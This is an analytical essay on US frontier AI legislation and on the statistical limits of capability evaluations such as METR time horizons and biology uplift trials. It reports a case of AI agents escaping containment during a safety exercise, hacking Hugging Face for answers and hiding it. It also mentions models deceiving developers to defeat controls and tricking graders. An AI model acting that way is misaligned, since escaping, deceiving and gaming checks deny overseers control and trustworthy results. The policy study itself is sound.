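### Three state laws

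California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report on each new model by the time they release it, tell the state about serious incidents and give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously.

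*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad policies if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check and later lawmakers can use. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

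The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended Act drops the ban and follows California's approach. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires independent audits.

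Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it starts on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audits follow a year later. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, shows in detail how such a law works.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

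The revenue threshold measures a company's size, not the danger of its model. It spares small firms the cost of compliance, but a start-up with billions in investment and few customers could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and have only the lighter duties. In the engrossed text, such a company must still publish basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents, but the main penalty section applies only to companies above the revenue threshold.

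### When a developer finds a dangerous ability

The Illinois text requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to judge "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer chooses the tests and the cut-offs. It must also explain which safeguards it applies in response to the results, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

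Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon until certain safeguards work. If its tests show that a new model has this ability and the company releases it without those safeguards, Illinois can fine the company for breaking its own framework. The test result is a legal trigger only because the company wrote that rule into its framework.

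A company could write a vaguer rule, or change an inconvenient one as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, makes a related criticism of an earlier California bill, warning that letting developers assess themselves can produce superficial compliance. Illinois's yearly audit addresses part of this problem, but the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and need not decide whether its thresholds are sensible.

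The finding also triggers reporting duties. When the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results. It must send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

A bad test result is not in itself a reportable incident. Under the engrossed text, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer in order to defeat controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the text excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. The exclusion has a good reason, since a developer that had to report every such result might test less, but it also means the state may learn of a worrying result only from the company's own summary.

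None of the three state laws lets an official block a release because a model is too capable. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum Illinois penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer group, which takes in just over $500 million a year.

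The engrossed Illinois text contains one outright prohibition. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and a developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The section does not let the agency refuse a statement because the model is dangerous.

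### The bill that would have barred a release

California came close to adopting a stricter rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess the risks of their largest models and keep the ability to shut them down completely. It would also have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon.

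The bill specified no test score, but a capability evaluation could have determined whether a release was lawful. A developer without adequate safeguards would have had to withhold its model if it found that the model gave real help to weapon makers. Under SB 53, the same developer must disclose its assessment and follow its own framework.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Critics had argued that developers could not foresee every risk, that the cost would fall hardest on small companies, and that fear of liability would discourage people from sharing models openly. Newsom also objected to how the bill selected models, warning that the small, single-purpose models it left out could be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so.

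SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. In 2024 both conditions applied to roughly the same models, but compute keeps getting cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a forecast that the cost of a 10²⁶-operation model would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would drop below $100 million in less than a year and a half, and a model just over the compute threshold would then be exempt. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar threshold.

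An early draft also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold, which would have made capability itself a trigger. Legislators removed the clause by the summer of 2024, after technology companies and trade associations objected.

### Why legislators count operations

A developer can calculate training compute before it starts training, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Nobody has to agree on what intelligence or danger means. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to prefer a low test score, much as a prisoner facing execution does, but it cannot easily hide thousands of chips running for months. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable.

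That relationship weakens as training methods improve. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in a little over two years, so a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched with 10²⁵. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after release, and a model can often solve harder problems if its user pays for more of it.

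*Boiler Wrecks* describes an extreme case in which a small model is trained only on material about building a nuclear or biological weapon. It compares this model with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train. That is about 0.3% of SB 1047's threshold (the article mistakenly says 3%). Nathan Calvin, who advised on SB 1047, replied to this kind of objection that very specialized small models are beyond the reach of any regulation. If he is right, a compute rule can reduce only part of the danger.

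Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that these thresholds do not measure danger. *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls the EU figure an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny, but not by itself determine what safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), because she considered the link between compute and risk too uncertain and too quick to change.

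Using a compute threshold as a filter is persuasive for models above it, where a false positive means some testing and paperwork for the company. It is less reassuring for models below it, because a dangerous model that the filter misses may never get a closer look. The EU can designate such a model under Annex XIII. The Illinois law has no equivalent provision, so someone would have to change its definition to cover the model. The state's first report with recommended updates is due by January 2029, two and a half years after the governor signed the law. If the eight-month estimate still holds, a developer will by then need only about a thirteenth of the compute to match a model that was at the threshold in 2026.

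## What would recent bills do to a developer whose model is found too capable?

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a developer whose model had one of six listed abilities could lose the model and the company, and the people responsible could go to prison. The bill, S. 5493, is the harshest of several federal proposals, none of which is law. A milder Senate bill from 2025 would require developers to take part in federal testing before releasing a model, but it sets no result the model must achieve.

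Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill.

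### Better than people at most things

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar also covered systems that only match human performance across a broad range. A model that only equals people therefore no longer qualifies, nor does one that beats them at many tasks but fewer than half.

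To apply the word "most", officials would have to count domains of mental work. If they divide it into ten domains and a model beats people in six, the model is superintelligent. If other officials split each of the remaining four domains in two, the same model wins in only six of fourteen and is legal. Officials would also have to choose which people to compare it with, since a model can outperform a typical adult at contract law and still lose to a good lawyer. Psychologists had the same difficulty in the 1920s, when they could not agree on how well an average adult should do on an intelligence test.

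Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, objected to this part of the plan on the day of the announcement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called it naive about the complexities of benchmarking and warned that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". He did not explain how, but an administration that wanted to ruin one company and spare another could exploit the counting problem by looking for a list of tasks that gave that result.

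The bill's second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, with no comparison to people. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, emphasizes the "or" between the two definitions, because a system could meet the second without being generally intelligent. Nobody can test directly for the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, so evaluators would have to test its parts, such as long-range planning, hacking and persuasion, and then judge whether a model that did well on each could combine them against human resistance.

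### Six traits, any one of which is enough

The bill's rule on "precursor" traits would probably affect a developer long before anyone had to settle what superintelligence is. According to Reason, which quotes the bill, a precursor is a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

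No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these traits, and deployment would include use inside the company. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, when they already possess it. Read literally, the ban would also cover investors, outside evaluators who hold a copy for testing, and anyone who had downloaded a model its developer gave away.

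Because one trait is enough, false alarms add up. Suppose that testers check a harmless model for all six traits, that each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The same rule makes dangerous models harder to miss. A model that had three of the traits would go undetected only if the tests missed all three, which happens in fewer than 3% of cases if each test misses 30% of the time. Whether better detection justifies the false alarms depends on what follows a positive result. If a positive result led to another round of tests, few people would object to a 26% rate of false alarms.

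Some of the traits are also a poor guide to danger. A model that can write a convincing liar for a novel, or bluff at poker, has the capacity to deceive humans. A model that can break into computers is useful to the people who defend them. In both examples, the test would find a real ability without showing that the model, or anyone using it, would do harm.

Reason's most damaging point is that the ban seems to cover AI that companies already have. The sponsors claimed in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, which are two of the six traits. Reason also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.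 People could argue about whether this means AI has "greatly" accelerated research, but Reason sees no such ambiguity in the word "automate".

A court might read the ban narrowly. It could decide that to "automate the process" of research means to do all of it, in which case a model that writes the code while people choose the experiments would fall outside the ban. Judges also give little weight to a press release when they interpret a statute. But a company's lawyers could hardly advise it to risk prison by relying on that reading.

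If Reason is right, measurement error would hardly matter for the leading models, because all of them would have at least one of the traits and no careful test could clear them. The rule would then amount to a general halt at the frontier, and people should defend or attack it as one. Accurate tests would matter more for the models just behind, where a company might not know whether its model had any of the traits.

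The bill requires a less certain prediction than Virginia's Sterilization Act, which required that the inmate be the "probable" parent of defective children. A precursor need only be something that "could" lead to superintelligence. The wording also seems to make a listed trait count automatically, so a developer could not defend itself by showing that its own model would never lead to superintelligence.

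### Who would make the finding?

The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules, with scientific advice from a board. According to the sponsors' summary, it would also monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their lifecycle. Courts would decide the penalties, and Ganglani writes that a judge could order a company dissolved.

To send a developer to prison, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system had the trait. The department's decisions would have to meet a lower standard. Companies can normally challenge a federal agency in court, but judges accept the agency's findings of fact if the evidence reasonably supports them. A test result could therefore be enough to keep a model off the market without being enough to convict its developer.

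Reason reports that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. In American criminal law, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An engineer who saw early signs that a model could hack and kept training it might commit a crime without being sure that it could. This gives developers a reason to stop early, as the sponsors intend, but also a reason not to test, since someone who never ran the test knows of less risk to disregard. The effect would depend largely on whether the department did its own testing or relied on what companies sent it.

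If the bill became law, a company could not at first train a new leading model. Stan reports that the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same threshold the EU uses, until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A future Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause by underfunding the department, even if no one found fault with the company's model.

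Once the pause ended, the company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department would supervise the removal of any dangerous ability found in the model, or the destruction of the model if it turned out to be superintelligent. A company that went ahead anyway would risk dissolution, and the individuals responsible would risk up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

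Casar is right that the bill would not pause all AI, but the pause would affect more than a few giant companies. A model at the bill's threshold would cost about $8 million to train in 2026, which many start-ups could afford. This estimate assumes that training costs are proportional to the number of operations and fall steadily, as in the forecast for models at SB 1047's threshold.

### Testing without a pass mark

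Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists one cosponsor from each party and records no action since the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it. The bill too will lapse in January.

The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. According to Congress Docket, a legislative tracking site, the program would run standardized and classified tests, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards using skilled attackers' methods, and would bring in independent assessors where feasible. Developers would receive formal reports on the risks found and possible safety measures. The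 department would also help Congress assess the dangers of superintelligence and of losing human oversight, and would draw up options for government control, up to nationalization.

A developer that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. Over a year, the minimum fine would total $365 million, or 73% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The top penalty for a repeat violation in Illinois, $3 million, equals three days of the minimum fine.

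The fine is for refusing to be tested. A company whose model did alarmingly well on the weapons tests would get a report of the results, and as long as it kept cooperating, nothing in this bill would stop it from releasing the model. This is an obvious weakness for anyone who fears wrongful inaction, since the government could learn of a serious danger and have no new power to deal with it. But the program would produce comparable results on many models, which every stricter bill needs and lacks, and researchers could later check those results against what the models went on to do.

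The table sets this design beside the three main rules in the Sanders-Casar bill:

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Sanction | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ban (S. 5493) | Beats people in most domains, or could disempower humanity | Courts, for penalties | Beyond reasonable doubt for prison | Destruction of the system, dissolution, up to 20 years | Congress repeals the ban |
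| Precursor ban (S. 5493) | Any one of six traits | Courts, for penalties | Beyond reasonable doubt for prison | Dissolution, up to 20 years | Supervised removal of the ability |
| Pause and approval (S. 5493) | Training with 10²⁵ operations or more | New department | No finding of danger needed for the pause | Dissolution or prison for defying it | Charter, then approval of each release |
| Federal testing (S. 2938) | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations without testing | Energy Department runs the tests | No finding of danger needed | At least $1 million a day | Join the program |

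### Waiting until the danger is imminent

Two other proposals from 2026 deal with individual models. A House bill from July would let officials restrict or stop a model. Anthropic's draft bill, from October, sets a demanding condition: an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

Illinois uses the same figures, but its law does not require the risk to be imminent. A capability score can hardly show that a danger is imminent. If a test finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, officials would still need evidence about who can use the model, whether its safeguards work and whether anyone is trying to make one. That evidence connects an ability to a harm, so requiring imminence would protect developers well against false alarms.

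A bar that requires imminent harm would protect the public less well. The best time to deal with a dangerous ability is usually before release, when one company holds the only copy of the model, but the harm may then be months away and so not imminent. Anthropic would also be subject to any such law, so it has an interest in a high bar, though that does not make the bar wrong.

A draft from the House is closer to what the states have done. In June, Obernolte and Trahan (2026), a Republican and a Democrat, set out the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists definitions for terms including frontier developers, safety frameworks, critical safety incidents and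 "independent verification organizations". These terms suggest that companies would write their own safety plans and outsiders would check them, much as in Illinois.

### Is it fair to act before any harm?

Reason's general complaint about the Sanders-Casar bill is that it would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Marcus similarly objects that the plan focuses on hypothetical dangers and neglects those AI already causes.

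Governments often act before harm occurs. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Congress set up licensing for civilian nuclear reactors in 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale plant opened. Casar appealed to this tradition when he told reporters that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". He overstated it, since most software and household goods go on sale without anyone's approval, but he was right about the industries that can kill many people at once.

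Criminal law does the same. It is a federal crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, even if the owner never releases it. An executive convicted under S. 5493 would likewise be punished for their own act, building or keeping a forbidden system, whatever the system had done. This answers much of Reason's complaint.

Both comparisons also show gaps in the ban on precursors. The law on biological agents considers the owner's purpose, so a vaccine laboratory can keep a dangerous microbe. An AI law would need a similar exception for a security team that keeps a model able to hack. Drug regulators rely on trials in which patients take the actual drug, so the evidence directly measures the outcome they care about, whereas a test for a precursor trait supports only a guess about what the trait may lead to. A drug company whose product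 fails a trial is also free to try another. The bill's charter system works roughly like a license, but a ban backed by prison must let people know in advance what is illegal, and the phrase "could lead to" is too vague for that.

The sponsors think waiting is worse. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic, and that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced. Several employees of AI companies agree with him. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Employees who support such a bill act against their employers' financial interest, which makes their warning more credible but does not show how likely the catastrophe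 is.

The sponsors can also point to an actual incident. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it violated their instructions. Compared with a test score, this is much better evidence that models with these abilities may use them in ways nobody wanted. But it does not show that they would try to overthrow anyone, and a narrower law on containment and hacking would address the incident more directly.

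Even a justified ban might fail to prevent the harm. S. 5493 would bind every developer in the United States, so no American company could gain by ignoring it, but foreign companies could continue. Marcus thinks a permanent, unilateral ban would guarantee that the United States fell behind. The sponsors would have the government seek international agreements, and Sanders urged President Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. That same week, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

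Marcus accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and he asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. He recommends basing a revised bill on wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Under that wording, developers could continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could build more capable systems only if they showed a competent independent authority, "with high assurance", that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

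This version gives a company something to aim for, which a permanent ban does not, and it puts the burden of proof on the party that knows the model best. But it requires evidence that is harder to produce. One convincing success is enough to show that a model can do something, while showing that it will stay under control means ruling out failures in situations that no one has tried. Until researchers agree on what counts as high assurance, an authority that took the phrase seriously might approve nothing, and the conditional permission would work much like the ban that Marcus opposes.

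## How well do capability scores measure danger?

A capability score is good evidence that a model can do the tasks it passed, weaker evidence that it cannot do the ones it failed, and poor evidence about whether anyone will be harmed. Its margin of error can easily be wider than the gap between the score and a legal cut-off. But Virginia counted a person's failures against her, while the recent bills would count a model's successes against its developer, and success is much less likely than failure to happen by accident.

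### From tasks to a number

To score a model, testers choose tasks, look for the set-up that brings out the model's best performance (elicitation), run the model several times, grade the attempts and combine the grades. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, does this to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

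The time horizon resembles a mental age, because both express performance in units taken from human performance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) draws on item response theory, which psychologists use to relate a person's ability to the chance of answering each question correctly. Psychologists normally work out a question's difficulty from people's answers, but Kwa and colleagues used the time people needed to complete each task.

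METR's first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. Skilled people made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks (METR, 2026).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a new model. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose the software that gives it tools and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set. A program grades the results, but people review any run that looks like cheating, since a model may trick the grading program instead of doing the work.

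### The same model at 70% and 100%

Elicitation can change a score by more than the gap between two generations of models. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. A law with a cut-off of 80% would apply to Astra if it were tested with the adapted set-up, but not with the standard one.

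The standard set-up is fairer for ranking companies' models, but the adapted one is more informative for judging danger, because a determined user will also look for the tools that work best. If a law did not specify the set-up, whoever ran the test would choose it.

Fixed cut-offs also become outdated quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1%. A legislature might then have treated a score of 50% as a sign of extraordinary ability. Eight months later, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had both scored above 50% on the standard set-up.

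Time horizons have moved just as fast. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, if a law took 18 months to pass and come into force, the horizon would double five times in that period, becoming 32 times as long.

A cut-off tied to a particular danger should stay useful for longer than one meant to pick out the most advanced models, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is no safer once twenty other models can do the same. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a danger of this kind, and even a perfect score on it would be very little evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

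### Seventy-four out of a hundred

Suppose that a law restricts any model able to pass 70% of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and that a model passes 74 out of 100. Those hundred tasks are a sample of all the tasks the testers could have written. If the results are independent, the standard error of the pass rate is:

√(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.044

For a model that passes 74 of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 83%, so the testers cannot say with confidence whether its true pass rate is above or below the 70% cut-off. A model that passes exactly 70% of all such tasks would pass 74 or more of a random hundred over a fifth of the time. The testers would need more than 460 tasks to distinguish 74% from 70% at this level of confidence.

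They would need even more if the tasks resembled one another. METR's suite of about 230 tasks comes from only about 80 families, and a model that solves one task in a family will often solve the others. Suppose the hundred hacking tasks came in 20 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family. They would then carry only as much information as 33 independent tasks:

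100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33

The 95% band would run from about 59% to 89%.

Repeated runs are of limited help. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More runs would have made the estimate for the mixed third more precise, but they could not have shown how GPT-5 would do on tasks that METR had not written.

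### How the curve produces a time horizon

METR fits a curve to each model's results. In March 2026, METR (2026) set out the formula in an analysis of its own assumptions. If a task takes a skilled person time *t*, the model's chance of success is:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is:

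*h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes and the 95% horizon is about five minutes. A statute that restricted models with "a time horizon of eight hours" would therefore be ambiguous unless it also stated the success rate.

Even at 50%, the figure for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% band as 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was close to the limit of what METR's suite could measure, and the suite had few long tasks for estimating the far end of the curve.

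The choice of tasks also affected the score. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, the time horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. Either set would have been a reasonable choice, but an eight-hour legal threshold would have applied to the model only if the public tasks were included.

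METR's oddest finding was that a model's estimated horizon can fall when the model does better on very easy tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine. The original curve had to slope gently to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, so it took longer to drop to 50%. Under a rule based on this curve, a developer could lower its model's official horizon by making the model more reliable on easy tasks.

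### Whose hours?

The horizon also depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, which is hard to measure. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

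Another correction works in the opposite direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore much better for measuring how fast models are improving than for placing one model above or below a line, as a legal cut-off requires.

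The choice of people used as the baseline can matter more than any of these corrections. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who regularly maintained it. A model's horizon would therefore be much longer if measured in contractors' hours. Similarly, Carrie Buck's quotient could change by 13 points depending on who was chosen as the average adult.

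The hours are also not equal units of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans thirty minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take about two. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of thirty is therefore much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Binet warned that his scale ranked children without strictly measuring them, and the same caution applies to time horizons.

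METR's November report added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Real timings would be expensive, because two experts each attempting fifty 32-hour tasks would need 3,200 hours, more than all the timed attempts in the original study combined. Terman faced the same problem at the top of his scale.

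Measurement is also getting harder because a program cannot grade work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own use, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet the newest models had reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast models are improving at them.

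### Does the test measure the dangerous ability?

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), the systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks mentioned earlier, was led by the Oxford Internet Institute and used 29 expert reviewers. Besides the contested definitions and missing evidence of validity, it found that only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. In most of the others, a reader could not tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

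Part of the problem is that general-purpose models have no single job. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) contrast them with systems built to predict one outcome, which testers can check against cases with known answers. For a general-purpose model, testers choose a broad ability such as reasoning and write questions that seem to need it. Wang and colleagues call the link between such abilities and real tasks "often quite tenuous". They recommend that regulators focus on how people use AI and rely on technical proxies sparingly. This advice is sensible for hiring or lending, where a regulator can examine the decisions, but it is harder to follow when someone could use a model to help make a pathogen, because the first harmful use might be the one regulators most need to prevent.

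Evidence from inside AI companies also suggests that tidy tests overstate what models can do. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. At 80% success, the real-world time horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. But METR had not measured the extrapolated horizons, and employees' tasks often depend on knowledge of the company that a new recruit would also lack.

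Real attacks involve complications that a simplified hacking test leaves out, so the test may exaggerate what a model could do alone. But a human attacker can give the model the parts of the job it does well and handle the rest.

### Do models help novices?

Randomized trials come closer to measuring the feared harm. Researchers give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare their performance. In 2024, OpenAI ran such a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students, who answered questions about the steps needed to create a biological threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

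Later models gave more help with written plans. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a small trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them.

In two trials published in February 2026, how much AI models helped novices depended on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biosecurity problems that they could solve at a computer. Those who used AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

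*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 participants attempted harmless tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

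Anyone relying on the computer-based trial would have expected a large effect in the laboratory. The laboratory trial does not show that AI had no effect, because the two percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to reveal a moderate effect. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

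There is less evidence of this kind on hacking. In 2024, Meta tested 62 of its employees, about half of them security experts and the rest novices, on one hacking challenge without its Llama 3 model and then on another with it. The novices completed about 22% more stages with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because they used the model in the second round.

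### Models that recognize a test

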